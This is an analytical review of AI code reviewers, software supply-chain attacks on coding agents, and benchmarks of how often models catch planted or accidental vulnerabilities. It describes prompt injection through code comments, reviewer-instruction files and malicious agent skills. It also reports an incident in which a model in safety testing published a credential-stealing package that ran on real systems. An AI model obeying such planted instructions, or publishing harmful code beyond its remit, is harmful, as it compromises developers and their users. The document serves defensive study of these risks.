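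Monperrus is probably right that many human approvals are close to worthless, but this shows only that an AI reviewer would be a useful addition, not that it could work alone. He reports no new experiment. His main evidence that agents are capable enough is that the best ones solve more than 80 percent of SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Agents in SWE-bench start with a description of the problem and succeed if their code passes existing tests. A reviewer looking for a backdoor has no such description, and the malicious code may pass every test.

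Monperrus gives several caveats of his own, and they are most serious when somebody is trying to deceive the reviewer:

- A human reviewer who is unsure will usually admit it, while a language model may silently approve the change.
- If the same family of models writes and reviews the code, it may overlook the same flaws both times.
- An attacker can hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a comment or a variable name. No defence fully solves this problem, which human reviewers don't have.

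Monperrus recommends leaving security approval to leading models that specialise in security, to counter shared blind spots. To counter silent approvals, he suggests using several independent reviewers and approving a change only if all of them agree. The benefit depends on whether the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of backdoors and their misses are unrelated, only 1 percent will get past both. If they miss the same ones, the second reviewer catches nothing extra. A false alarm from any reviewer will also hold up the change.

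On the third caveat, Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7 percent chance of getting Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, to follow a planted instruction at least once. The rate for the older Sonnet 4.5 was 40.7 percent. The trend is encouraging, but an attacker could get many attempts by submitting many pull requests.

Monperrus would keep human reviewers for high-risk changes, regulated code, and changes that depend on requirements the agents don't have. This is sensible, but a person or tool has to recognise those changes first. An attacker will choose the kind of change that gets the least attention, and Monperrus lists dependency updates and refactors (which reorganise code without altering what it does) among the routine work that agents can approve. The deleted ownership check arrived in a refactor, and Lamb and colleagues warn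 that attackers hide code in dependency updates.

### Review products from Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub

The companies that sell AI reviewers make more modest claims. Their general products check for bugs and vulnerabilities and have no category for malicious intent. These products could still catch a backdoor by reporting the flaw it creates, as a SAST tool might, and they are more likely than a SAST tool to identify what the code is for.

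Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a service that has several agents examine a pull request in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem in the context of the whole codebase. The service then checks their findings against the code's behaviour to remove false alarms. By default it looks mainly for bugs that would break a live system. The average review takes 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, so reviewing Datadog's 10,000 weekly pull requests would cost at least $150,000 a week. Monperrus's description of agent reviews as "instantaneous, deterministic, and auditable" doesn't fit this service well, and Doutre and colleagues call language-model checks nondeterministic.

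Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 percent. This figure doesn't measure how many flaws the service missed. Anthropic leaves the approval of pull requests to people.

OpenAI's *Codex Security* describes a tool that scans a repository commit by commit. The tool first builds a threat model, which describes what the system does, what it trusts and where attackers could get in. It then looks for likely vulnerabilities and tries to reproduce them in a sandbox before reporting them. For the billing application, it could in principle log in as one customer and request another's invoice. According to OpenAI's FAQ, the tool scans merged commits and the repository's history, so it would find the missing check only after the merge.

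GitHub's Copilot code review examines a pull request's diff, title and description, along with the rest of the repository, and then comments on the change. GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests* describes a separate, narrower scanner for languages and frameworks that CodeQL doesn't support. The scanner's nine categories include broken access control, but the examples listed for that category are unsafe file paths, forged requests and redirects, and don't include a missing ownership check.

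| Product | What it examines | What it reports | Effect on merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datadog's BewAIre | The diff and metadata, with further investigation if suspicious | Malicious or benign, with reasons | Alerts security staff |
| Anthropic's Code Review | The diff in the context of the codebase | Bugs, ranked by severity | None, unless a team builds its own block |
| OpenAI's Codex Security | Merged commits and repository history | Vulnerabilities, with evidence and suggested fixes | None, as it runs after the merge |
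| GitHub's Copilot code review | The diff, its description and the repository | Comments and suggested fixes | Can count as an approval if switched on |
| GitHub's AI Scan | Changes in languages that CodeQL doesn't support | Vulnerabilities in nine categories | None |

These products make it easier to state the requirements that rule-based tools lack. Someone still has to think of each requirement, but can express it in a sentence of English. Teams can edit OpenAI's threat model, and they can give Anthropic's reviewer instructions in a file called `REVIEW.md`. Anthropic's sample file includes an instruction to check that database queries stay within the caller's own customer account, which is almost the rule the billing application needed.

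Instructions can also weaken a review. Anthropic suggests that teams might skip lock files and machine-written branches, which would exempt much of what a coding agent produces from review. According to GitHub, Copilot takes its instructions from the branch under review so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. A malicious pull request could therefore include instructions for its own reviewer. AI Scan avoids this risk because it ignores such instruction files.

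Copilot doesn't review dependency files such as `package.json`, so a team needs a separate check for harmful packages. By default, it reviews a pull request only when asked, and an automatic review doesn't repeat when the author adds more code. Until August 2026, automatic reviews excluded pull requests from other companies' bots and were limited for those from Copilot's own agent (GitHub, 2026).

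GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (September 2026) announced an option that counts Copilot's approval towards the number a repository requires. The option is off by default, and new commits cancel the approval. With it enabled, a repository that requires one approval could merge a change that no person has read, which is close to what Monperrus proposes. Yet GitHub's *Application card* warns that Copilot may miss problems, especially in large or complex changes, and advises teams to add a careful human review.

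## The view that scanners do not examine much of what AI agents change

Most AI reviewers run when somebody opens a pull request. By then a coding agent may have installed and run several packages, and loaded outside instructions that never become part of the project. People who hold this fourth view think the accuracy of scanners matters less than their coverage, the share of malicious material they examine.

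A scanner that examines a share c of all malicious items and has a recall of r on those catches a share cr overall. With 90 percent recall and 50 percent coverage, it catches 45 percent. Perfect recall would raise that only to 50 percent, while full coverage would raise it to 90 percent. Nobody seems to have measured c for code that arrives through AI agents, so the argument that coverage is low rests on particular gaps and the incidents that exposed them.

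### Packages that run before a pull request exists

An agent trying out a package installs it immediately, and the package's code can run on the developer's machine long before there is a pull request for dependency review to check. Dependency review will never check the package if the agent removes it before opening a pull request, or runs it with a command such as `npx`, which fetches and runs a package without adding it to the project.

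*How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports data that the firm Bloom Security collected from dozens of organisations. Agents installed about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on some developers' machines, not counting indirect dependencies. Bloom sells protection against this risk. Its figures don't include the number of these packages that later appeared in a pull request, which would be more useful here.

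*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) summarises a case that the security firm Mandiant reported in September 2026. An attacker hijacked an AI coding assistant's session at a software company, and the assistant recommended a poisoned PyPI package. The package stole access tokens and source code once it was on the machine, so a warning on the pull request would have come after the theft. The attacker then released a worm that spread to about 100 of the company's repositories.

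Package managers have started to close this gap. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July that version 12 of npm no longer runs a dependency's install scripts unless the user allows them. Guo and colleagues found such scripts in most malicious npm packages, so the new default blocks the way this malware usually starts. A project's `package.json` lists the scripts it permits, and GitHub (2026) advises developers to commit that list, so a new approval appears in the next pull request. But an agent that can run commands can probably approve a script itself, and the script would then run before anyone reviewed the approval.

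The new default also does not stop code that runs when a program loads the package, and an agent usually loads a new package within minutes to test its work.

Waiting periods also cover that case. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, in six minutes (InfoQ, *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*, 2026). An outside researcher publicly identified them within 20 minutes, according to Linsley's *Postmortem* (2026). A package manager that refused any version less than a day old would have blocked them all.

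Since April 2026, pnpm, an alternative to npm, has refused such versions by default. Robert, who checked the release dates in the registry, notes that npm gained a similar setting in February but leaves it off by default. GitHub made Dependabot wait three days before proposing a new version, except for security updates. That wait does not apply to packages that an agent installs.

A waiting period can also delay a security fix. npm's changelog lists a warning for when the wait blocks such a fix, and an option to exempt chosen packages. Waiting helps only if somebody finds the malware before the period ends, so its protection depends on the scanners and researchers who watch the registries.

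A team that installs strictly from its lockfile keeps the package versions recorded there, even if an attacker later publishes a malicious one. But when an agent adds a new package, the lockfile records the agent's choice, even if that package is malicious.

Some vendors now check packages at installation. SafeDep offers a free tool, PMG, that does this, and Adebayo reports that Bloom stopped a customer's agent from installing one package. A publishing flaw left that package open to takeover, but Adebayo does not report that it contained malware.

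### Package names that models invent

If an agent recommends a package that doesn't exist, a malicious-package scanner has no files to inspect and an SCA tool has no record to match.

Spracklen and colleagues presented the best-known measurement of how often models recommend nonexistent packages at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models, and about 19.7 percent of the recommended packages did not exist, according to Vaughan (2026). When they ran the same prompts ten times each, 43 percent of the invented names appeared every time, according to Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution* (2026). An attacker can therefore prompt a model repeatedly, note the names that recur, and expect other users to receive them too.

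Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and Churilov gives the study's averages as 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open ones. He found rates of 3.6 to 5.0 percent for five models from 2025 and 2026. These are close to the earlier commercial average, so comparing them with the overall average of 19.7 percent would greatly exaggerate the progress. The clearest improvement is among the best open models. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model he tested, invented 4.8 percent of the packages it named.

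Small models still name nonexistent packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and found that 24.7 percent of the Python packages they named did not exist. One of the small models invented 48,330 of the 100,896 packages it named. A company that runs a small model on its own machines to keep its code private may therefore face several times the risk implied by Churilov's figures.

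The same study tested seven ways of reducing the rate. Retrieval, which IntelGuard also uses, worked best and brought the rate down to 11.5 percent. Three of the other methods raised it. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes checking package names while the model is still writing them, which could in principle stop it from producing any name that isn't in the registry.

Checking whether a package exists cannot catch an invented name that an attacker has already registered. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small local models were already on PyPI, as low-quality squats or lookalikes of real packages. Churilov counts a name as invented only if no package had it when the model answered, so his rates cover the names that attackers could still take but not those they have already taken. *Names Can Hurt* added a second check for suspicious existing packages, along with retries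 and a fallback model, and obtained clean code for 76 percent of 300 prompts.

Registries could also block registration of the names that models invent most often. The 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented are under 5 percent of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but they make up about 42 percent of the mentions (2,699 of 6,363). PyPI already prohibits some names, and four of the npm names belong to an organisation's private range, where outsiders can't register anything. Blocking the others would take little effort and remove a good part of the risk. However, the remaining mentions are spread over some 2,200 names, and the next models will probably invent new ones.

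An invented package name can spread without an attacker, as react-codeshift did. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the name to a commit of 17 October 2025 that added 47 AI-written skills to a public repository. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. At least two of these skills told agents to run react-codeshift, a plausible blend of the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. By the time Eriksen registered the name himself in January 2026, 237 repositories contained the instruction.

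That number is less alarming than it sounds, because all the copies came from one source, mostly as direct forks, and none was in a major project. Eriksen's empty package had about 74 downloads on its first day, which he attributes to registry mirrors and security scanners, and then between one and four a day. He concludes that AI agents made the later downloads, because downloads of unused packages normally drop to zero. That is a reasonable guess, but the downloads would look the same if a person had copied the command.

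Dependency review would not have helped, because the package name was in a text file for agents, not in a list of dependencies. Eriksen recommends checking that every package named in a skill exists and comes from the expected publisher.

Trent also describes a case from safety tests that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that named a missing Python package. It created the package with code for stealing credentials and published it on PyPI, believing it was still in a simulation. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI removed it. A one-day waiting period would have protected all 15.

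### Configuration files, skills and plugins

Many projects contain settings files that can start a program. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* lists examples for the editors VS Code and Cursor, the agents Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and three package managers. Some run a command when a developer installs dependencies or runs tests. Others run one when somebody opens the folder or starts an agent session, usually after a single request to trust the project. SCA tools don't cover these files because they aren't dependencies. A SAST rule for application code is also unlikely to match, because the file may contain only a short command that runs another file.

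In June 2026 a worm called Miasma used this method in 121 repositories. In the commit that SafeDep examined, five small files each launched a sixth file, a heavily encoded program of over four megabytes that stole credentials. The commit was disguised as a routine dependency update, and its title included a tag that makes build systems skip their automatic runs. Apiiro's rules for obfuscated code might well have flagged the large file, so the problem was getting a scanner to run on it.

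*Shai-Hulud's New Frontier* (Yassin and Rapoport, 2026) describes a later worm that spread the same way on a much larger scale. It affected more than 800 npm packages and added startup commands for VS Code and Claude Code to every branch it could reach. Yassin and Rapoport present these commands as the attackers' response to npm's ban on install scripts less than a month earlier. But Miasma had used the technique before the ban, so attackers would probably have adopted it anyway. Trent points out that the commands can remain after a developer uninstalls the malicious package, because they are stored elsewhere.

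Yassin and Rapoport recommend scanning every branch and requiring a named owner to approve any change to these files. Approval is a good safeguard for pull requests into a protected branch, but it doesn't protect a developer who opens an unmerged branch to look at it, and a worm with a stolen token can commit directly to unprotected branches.

Skills are harder to scan because the harmful part may be instructions in plain English. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that a malicious skill can direct an agent to misuse files and accounts it is already allowed to use. The skill needs no exploit, so there may be no suspicious code for a rule to match. Vaughan describes an attack that Liu and colleagues published in May 2026, in which a skill steers an agent towards installing a package of the attacker's choice.

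Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* gives the best available comparison between packages and skills, because one attacker used both in July 2026 to spread variants of the same credential-stealing program. Defenders spotted the first of two PyPI packages in under two hours and the second within one hour. The skills turned malicious on 11 July and stayed on the marketplace skills.sh until 2 August, often on its trending list. The marketplace and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report, so nearly all of the three-week delay was in noticing them.

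The marketplace counted more than 1.7 million installs, but that total combines several skills and includes repeat installs, and Zenity doesn't know how many people were affected. Both PyPI packages were detected quickly, but downloads were still recorded until 26 July.

A single scan at the time of listing would have missed these skills. They first appeared on 5 July as exact copies of legitimate ones and became malicious six days later. The harmful instruction was in a separate setup guide that the agent opened only when it needed to install something. A useful scanner would have to repeat its checks after each change and read every document a skill refers to. Zenity found the campaign by running skills in large batches and watching what they did.

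Several security firms now scan skills, but their results differ enormously:

- Snyk (2026) put the chance that a skill contains a critical flaw at 13 percent. According to Trent, this includes exposed secrets, which need not be malicious.
- Koi counted 341 malicious skills when the marketplace ClawHub had 2,857, and 824 when it had over 10,700. The share fell from about 12 percent to under 8 percent, although the number more than doubled.
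- A study that Trent cites confirmed only 157 malicious skills among nearly 100,000, or about 0.2 percent.

Differences between marketplaces may explain some of this, but a fortyfold gap suggests that the researchers also used very different standards for calling a skill malicious. The counts do not measure how many malicious skills each tool missed.

Plugins, which add functions to an agent, have a similar problem. Marketplaces can pin a plugin to one reviewed commit, as a lockfile does for a package. In September 2026 the firm AIR Security disclosed that four major coding agents never checked whether the code they received matched the pinned commit. Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could substitute other code, and the agent would still report a successful installation. Trent writes that Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their agents, Google withdrew Gemini CLI instead of repairing it,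 and Microsoft had no fix for Copilot when AIR published. AIR demonstrated the flaw, but Trent mentions no attack that used it.

### Published packages that differ from their source

A developer or an agent may check a tool's public source code before installing it, but the registry supplies a separate copy that need not match that code.

The npm package codexui-android provided a working web interface for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and had between 27,000 and 29,000 weekly downloads. Eriksen reports in *Legitimate-Looking Codex Remote UI Secretly Steals Your AI Tokens* that about a month after the package's release, new versions began sending users' Codex login tokens to an outside server. The server's name imitated an error-reporting service. The token-stealing code was only in the npm package, and the source on GitHub stayed clean, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI Codex tool with over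 29,000 downloads*.

A scan of the GitHub repository would have found nothing. A malicious-package scanner could have caught the theft, yet it went on for about a month before Eriksen reported it. For that kind of scanner, the problem was detection more than coverage. A three-day waiting period would not have helped. A lockfile would not have protected users of two related Android apps, because the apps always fetched the newest version.

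The security firm Corgea concludes that teams should verify the package they install, not just its repository. One way is to rebuild the package from source and compare the result with the published version. But many packages differ from their source harmlessly because the build compiles or compresses the code, so a simple comparison would raise many false alarms.

Build provenance, a signed record of which repository and automated build produced a package, avoids the comparison. If a registry or a team required it, a publisher could no longer upload altered files by hand without leaving some sign.

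Zenity's attacker got around this idea easily. The public source of one of the two PyPI packages was a decoy. Its automated workflow downloaded a finished package that the attacker had uploaded separately, then published that file to PyPI under the workflow's own identity. A record naming the workflow would have been accurate but would not have helped anyone judge what the package contained.

In the TanStack attack, the repository and the build system belonged to legitimate developers. Linsley reports that the attacker extracted a publishing credential from the memory of a build server, without stealing any npm password or token. According to SC Media, the malicious versions carried valid provenance at level 3 of SLSA, an industry standard for build security, so they would have passed every standard signature check. Yassin and Rapoport point out that provenance can prove that a trusted workflow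 published a package, but not that the code entering the workflow was authorised.

The identity behind the record can also be wrong. Adebayo reports that npm's Trusted Publishing, which lets a named workflow publish without a stored password, identified a repository by its name rather than its permanent number. Bloom found that this exposed more than 1,500 packages to takeover. GitHub fixed the flaw on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported it.

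### Are these only gaps in deployment?

Defenders of today's scanners can reply that none of this calls for a new kind of detector. Somebody only has to run the existing ones earlier and on more files. The July campaign supports them, since much the same malware lasted under two hours on PyPI, where people were looking for it, and three weeks among skills. By late 2026 vendors had already extended coverage a good deal:

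| Control | What it covers | On by default? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm 12 | Install scripts, and dependencies from Git or web addresses | Yes | Code that runs when a program loads the package |
| pnpm 11 | Versions less than 24 hours old | Yes | Malware that nobody finds within a day |
| npm's minimum release age | New versions, for a period the user sets | No | Malware that outlasts the period |
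| Dependabot's waiting period | Updates that Dependabot proposes, for three days | Yes | Packages that an agent installs itself |
| PMG | Packages at the moment of installation | No, a separate tool | Malware that SafeDep has not identified |
| Clawdex | Skills that Koi has found to be malicious | No, a separate service | New skills and recently altered ones |
| Build provenance | The link between a package and its build | Depends on the publisher | Malicious source code or a hijacked build |

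The reply is convincing for known malware in packages. Looking up a package's name and version before installation is quick and raises few false alarms, and a three-day wait allows time for most malicious packages to be recorded as such. Together, the lookup and the wait would close much of the gap between installation and the pull request.

The case for wider scanning is weaker for malware that nobody has recorded, because scanning more packages produces more false alarms. GuardDog wrongly flagged about 2.5 percent of popular npm packages. At that rate, a developer whose agents install 350 packages a month would get about nine false alarms a month, and a thousand such developers would get roughly 9,000. The number should fall over time, since many installations would repeat packages the team had already cleared. But a developer whose agent is repeatedly stopped by false alarms may well turn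 the scanner off.

An agent can also change many of these controls, because they are in a project's settings or on the developer's machine. Trent recommends sending package installations through a company's own server, which can apply a waiting period and a list of approved packages whatever the agent does. This would have stopped the poisoned PyPI package in Mandiant's case if the package was new or unapproved. The skills that Zenity found would still have worked, because they also included instructions for agents to download a program directly from the attacker's website. Blocking that download requires a sandbox that limits which websites the agent can reach.

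## How often AI reviewers find subtle flaws in tests

Wider coverage doesn't help if an AI reviewer examines a pull request containing a backdoor but misses it. Datadog's figures for BewAIre come from its own tests on data it assembled, but since 2025 other researchers have tested AI reviewers on flaws they identified beforehand.

*GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) reports an early test of Copilot's reviewer, then in public preview, on seven collections of deliberately vulnerable code. The collections contained hundreds of documented vulnerabilities, but Copilot wrote fewer than 20 comments, mostly about spelling or style. On WebGoat, an insecure application for training developers, it reviewed 1,011 files and made one comment, about a typing error.

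The test was harsh in some ways, since a pull request with a thousand files is far larger than normal and nobody told Copilot to look for security problems. But Copilot did no better on a short example of SQL injection, where it again commented only on spelling. The study is now useful mainly as a baseline for judging how much AI reviewers have improved.

### 265 changes that introduced real vulnerabilities

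*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a much more careful test called SecPRBench. It contains 265 C, C++ and Rust code changes that introduced vulnerabilities into nine widely used open-source projects, including the browser Firefox, the JavaScript engine V8 and the encryption library OpenSSL. Developers wrote and merged these vulnerabilities by accident, and the projects fixed them between January 2025 and June 2026.

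Security records usually identify the fix for a vulnerability but not the change that caused it. Yang and colleagues had a language-model agent start from each fix and trace the affected code back through the project's history to the change that probably caused the flaw. Because such tracing is unreliable, they checked each result by running an input that triggers the flaw on three versions of the project: before the change, after the change, and after the change with the later fix added. A case passed if the input triggered the flaw only in the second version.

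Automatic checks, mostly of this kind, confirmed 217 of the 265 cases. People judged the other 48, sometimes because the flaw depended on the timing of parallel tasks or an old version no longer ran properly. Seven of those 48 are attempted repairs that left an existing flaw in place.

The reviewer receives the diff, the commit message and the project's files, but has no access to the project's later history or the web. Its prompt is a general request to find security failures, with no hint about the particular one. The median change covers four files and 173 lines, far less than Copilot had to read with WebGoat.

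### Why credit requires the root cause

AI reviewers get credit for a finding only if they explain what triggers the failure, which operation becomes unsafe and which security condition the code violates. One case comes from Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code. A change made one function expect table numbers from a different numbering system, but an unchanged caller kept supplying the old numbers, so the program could access the wrong table. A reviewer gets credit for explaining this mismatch, but not for a general warning that the number might be out of range, because a number can be in range and still refer to the wrong table.

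Results on repaired code show why naming the right file should not be enough for credit. Yang and colleagues also gave the models a version of each change that included the later fix. Of the reports on these versions that contained any findings, 92 percent still named a file involved in the original flaw. If naming the file were enough, the models would have been credited with finding the flaw in 75 percent of reviews of the fixed code. They correctly explained the flaw in only 63 percent of reviews of the flawed code.

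Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether each finding matched the known flaw, although it was also one of the models under test. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with 96.9 percent of its verdicts on 2,143 reports. Switching from Sonnet to Opus as judge changed only seven of Opus's own results, four in its favour and three against. Opus showed little sign of favouring itself, though both judges come from the same company and could share some errors.

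### What eight models found

| Model | Flaws found | Recall | Recall on memory-safety flaws | Recall on logic errors | Estimated cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 | 78.1% | 84.0% | 69.8% | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 | 76.2% | 82.4% | 67.4% | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 | 74.7% | 85.6% | 62.8% | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 | 74.0% | 85.6% | 61.6% | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 | 59.2% | 68.8% | 44.2% | $0.83 |
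| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 | 55.8% | 69.6% | 43.0% | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 luna | 147 | 55.5% | 68.8% | 44.2% | $0.02 |
| MiniMax M3 | 86 | 32.5% | 40.0% | 18.6% | $3.33 |

The differences among the top four models are too small to rank them. Every model did worse on logic errors than on memory-safety flaws. Memory-safety flaws let a program read or write memory that it shouldn't, and logic errors make it do the wrong thing in some other way.

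The top four models did better than the rest on flaws that were hard to find. Every model except MiniMax M3 found at least 90 percent of the flaws that at least six of the other seven models found. The top four found 48 to 57 percent of the flaws that only one to three other models found, while the next three found only 10 to 19 percent. GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol missed, and missed only four that the older model found. A detection rate measured on last year's model may therefore be badly out of date.

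Finding three in four of these flaws is impressive, because all of them had got past the projects' own checks. The rate is also far above CodeQL's 21 percent on vulnerable C and C++ code in Tang and colleagues' test, though the two tests used different code. But SecPRBench contains only flaws that somebody eventually found, so it leaves out any too subtle for anyone to notice.

Some of these vulnerabilities may also have been in the models' training data. For five models, Yang and colleagues could compare recall on flaws fixed before and after the training cutoff. Four had lower recall on the later flaws, by 6.5 to 9.7 percentage points, while GPT-6 sol's was slightly higher. All of these differences could be due to chance. A newly planted backdoor can't be in the training data, so if the drop is real, the lower figures are a better guide to how often these models would detect one.

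### Flaws that every model missed

None of the eight models found 23 of the flaws, more than half of which were logic errors. This bears on Monperrus's proposal to have several independent reviewers approve each change. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 missed 21.9, 23.8 and 25.3 percent of the flaws. If their misses were unrelated, the share that got past all three would be

0.219 × 0.238 × 0.253 ≈ 1.3 percent,

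or three or four flaws out of 265. In fact 27 got past all three. Using three reviewers still raised recall from 78 to 90 percent, which is well worth having, but the other five models added only four more flaws.

Yang and colleagues can't say why the misses overlap so much. The flaws may be very hard to find, or the models may share gaps in their training. The judge's criteria may also have been too strict in some cases, in which case a few of the 23 were not really missed.

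### Right file, wrong mechanism

In 68 percent of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file involved in the flaw but described a different mechanism. In another 22 percent, it reported nothing.

For example, a nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data, left a request pointing to memory that curl releases when it closes the connection, so curl could use that memory after releasing it. All eight models reported a problem in that file. Four wrote that curl never released the memory, nearly the opposite mistake, and the three GPT models called the line a logic bug. A developer who believed that the memory was never released might add code to release it and leave the real flaw in place.

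A wrong diagnosis can still be useful if it makes an experienced developer look closely at the right file. But the typical change has only four files, so naming one doesn't narrow the search much.

Recall also fell when understanding the flaw required reading more files. It averaged 69.6 percent when one file was enough and 38.5 percent when the explanation involved five or more. The models could open any file in the project, so lack of access doesn't explain the drop.

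### Two security harnesses with opposite effects

The results above come from general-purpose coding harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and direct its work. Yang and colleagues also tested two harnesses designed for security, and one lowered recall while the other raised it.

OpenAI's Codex Security, running on GPT-5.6 sol, had a recall of 47.5 percent, 8.3 points lower than the same model achieved in the ordinary harness. Most of the drop came from reviews that reported nothing. Codex Security also cost about five times as much. The test may underrate the product, because Yang and colleagues had it scan the diff without long builds or tests, while OpenAI advertises its ability to reproduce suspected vulnerabilities. A tool that reports only what it can support will also miss more, and SecPRBench doesn't measure whether Codex Security's findings were more often correct.

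Anthropic's Defending Code harness, running on Claude Opus 5.5, raised recall from 73.8 to 81.5 percent on the 260 changes for which it finished. It found all ten flaws involving the timing of parallel tasks, while no model in an ordinary harness found more than six. It also found six of the flaws that all eight models had missed.

The harness improved on Opus alone but gave developers much more to read. It produced 8.4 findings per review, compared with 2.5 for Opus alone, and cost about ten times as much. Each report that listed one of those six flaws contained 14 to 32 findings. A developer who read only the first finding in each report would have caught at most 55 percent of the flaws with either set-up.

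### Rejecting a change without identifying its flaw

SecPRBench gives no credit for a correct rejection with the wrong explanation. MalPR-Bench, which *From Verdict to Diagnosis* introduced in August 2026, records rejections and explanations separately. It has 89 malicious pull requests and 50 benign ones from 44 repositories in eight language families.

These cases are only loosely "malicious". Most come from incomplete repairs in real projects or from published security fixes with a protection left out or removed. Twelve are previously unknown vulnerabilities in production code. The researchers used 14 cases to develop their own reviewer, PRGuard, and kept the other 75 for testing.

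One of the twelve is the flaw in authorization between projects, mentioned in the section on rule-based analysis. CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial AI reviewer, rejected the pull request containing it, but because of an unrelated problem with how the user's software displayed a secret. Fixing only that problem would have left one project's data open to users of another.

The researchers ran CodeRabbit on 31 of the cases. The table compares its results with those of PRGuard running on the model DeepSeek v4-pro. The CodeRabbit figures for the 19 cases from project histories are calculated by subtraction.

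| Cases | CodeRabbit rejects | CodeRabbit identifies the flaw | PRGuard rejects | PRGuard identifies the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 | 24 | 16 | 22 | 22 |
| 17 with unsafe code or a removed check | 15 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 14 in which a necessary check was never added | 9 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 19 from project histories | 14 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 that PRGuard discovered | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |

Eight of CodeRabbit's 24 rejections were for the wrong reason, and six of those eight were on vulnerabilities that PRGuard had found while running on GPT-5.5. On the 19 cases not found this way, the two tools identified the same number of flaws, so PRGuard's lead comes entirely from cases that its own method had selected. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* acknowledges that these cases can't establish that PRGuard is better in general. They show that a commercial reviewer can reject a dangerous change and still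 misdirect the repair, but how often this happens in ordinary work is uncertain.

A reviewer can also identify a flaw without rejecting the change. In 37 further cases, the change removed a protection and the reviewer could see the removal. PRGuard running on GPT-5.5 identified the flaw in all 37 but rejected only 26 of the changes. Counting only rejections would have understated how often it found flaws.

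These 37 cases are encouraging for the billing application, because the deleted ownership check would also appear in the diff. A missing check is harder to catch when an agent writes a new invoice function without one, because the diff contains no deleted lines to attract attention. The researchers tried 12 cases of this kind. With only the diff, PRGuard rejected one on GPT-5.5, for the wrong reason, and none on DeepSeek. With its full method, which gathers related code from the repository, it rejected six on GPT-5.5 and five on DeepSeek.

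Access to the repository isn't always enough, though. CodeRabbit identified the flaw in 16 of 24 cases where the evidence was in the changed files, but in none of the seven where it was elsewhere. In a separate trial, OpenAI's Codex agent could search the whole repository. On three flaws that required comparing the change with similar code in another file, it rejected the change in four of six runs but never identified the flaw. These samples are small, but the results are consistent with SecPRBench, where recall dropped when a flaw involved several files.

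A rejection for the wrong reason blocks the merge only temporarily. The author, which may be a coding agent that responds to review comments automatically, can fix the reported problem and resubmit the change. The reviewer then has one less reason to reject it.

An AI reviewer can reach different verdicts on the same code. When the researchers ran PRGuard twice on 44 pull requests, its decision on whether to reject changed for 18 percent of them with GPT-5.5 and 25 percent with DeepSeek.

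### Why the detection rates can't be ranked

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, tested AI reviewers on past vulnerabilities at Airbnb, their employer. GPT-5.5 did best on 40 pull requests that had introduced flaws, finding 57 percent. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 72 percent. This result also followed a round of improvements to the prompt, and Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri acknowledge that such tuning can fit a prompt too closely to the test cases. Sonnet 4.6 did best at searching repositories that already contained a flaw, finding it in 69 percent of 49 cases, so the best model depended on the task even within one company's code.

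Three further benchmarks use planted flaws. In *SEVRA-BENCH* (2026), the three strongest reviewers rejected more than about 70 percent of the malicious pull requests in every condition, while weaker ones rejected less than 40 percent in some conditions. In *PRWeaver* (2026), three review tools running Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 56 to 67 percent of the 208 malicious cases when they received the whole change at once, and fewer in other conditions. In *CyberDual* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 caught 85 percent of valid planted flaws and Claude Opus 4.8 88 percent.

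| Test | Accidental or planted flaws | Languages | Verdict or diagnosis | Models or products | Told to look for security flaws? | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecPRBench | Accidental | C, C++, Rust | Diagnosis | Eight models, including GPT-6 sol and Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 32.5–78.1% |
| MalPR-Bench, 31 cases | Real flaws, some rebuilt from later fixes | Several | Both, scored separately | CodeRabbit | Product's own instructions | 77% rejected, 52% identified |
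| Airbnb | Real flaws from production | Airbnb's own code | Diagnosis | GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Yes | Best results: 57% in pull requests, 69% in repositories |
| Amro and Alalfi | Deliberately vulnerable code | Several, including Java, JavaScript and C | Comments that identify the flaw | Copilot in early 2025 | No | Close to zero |

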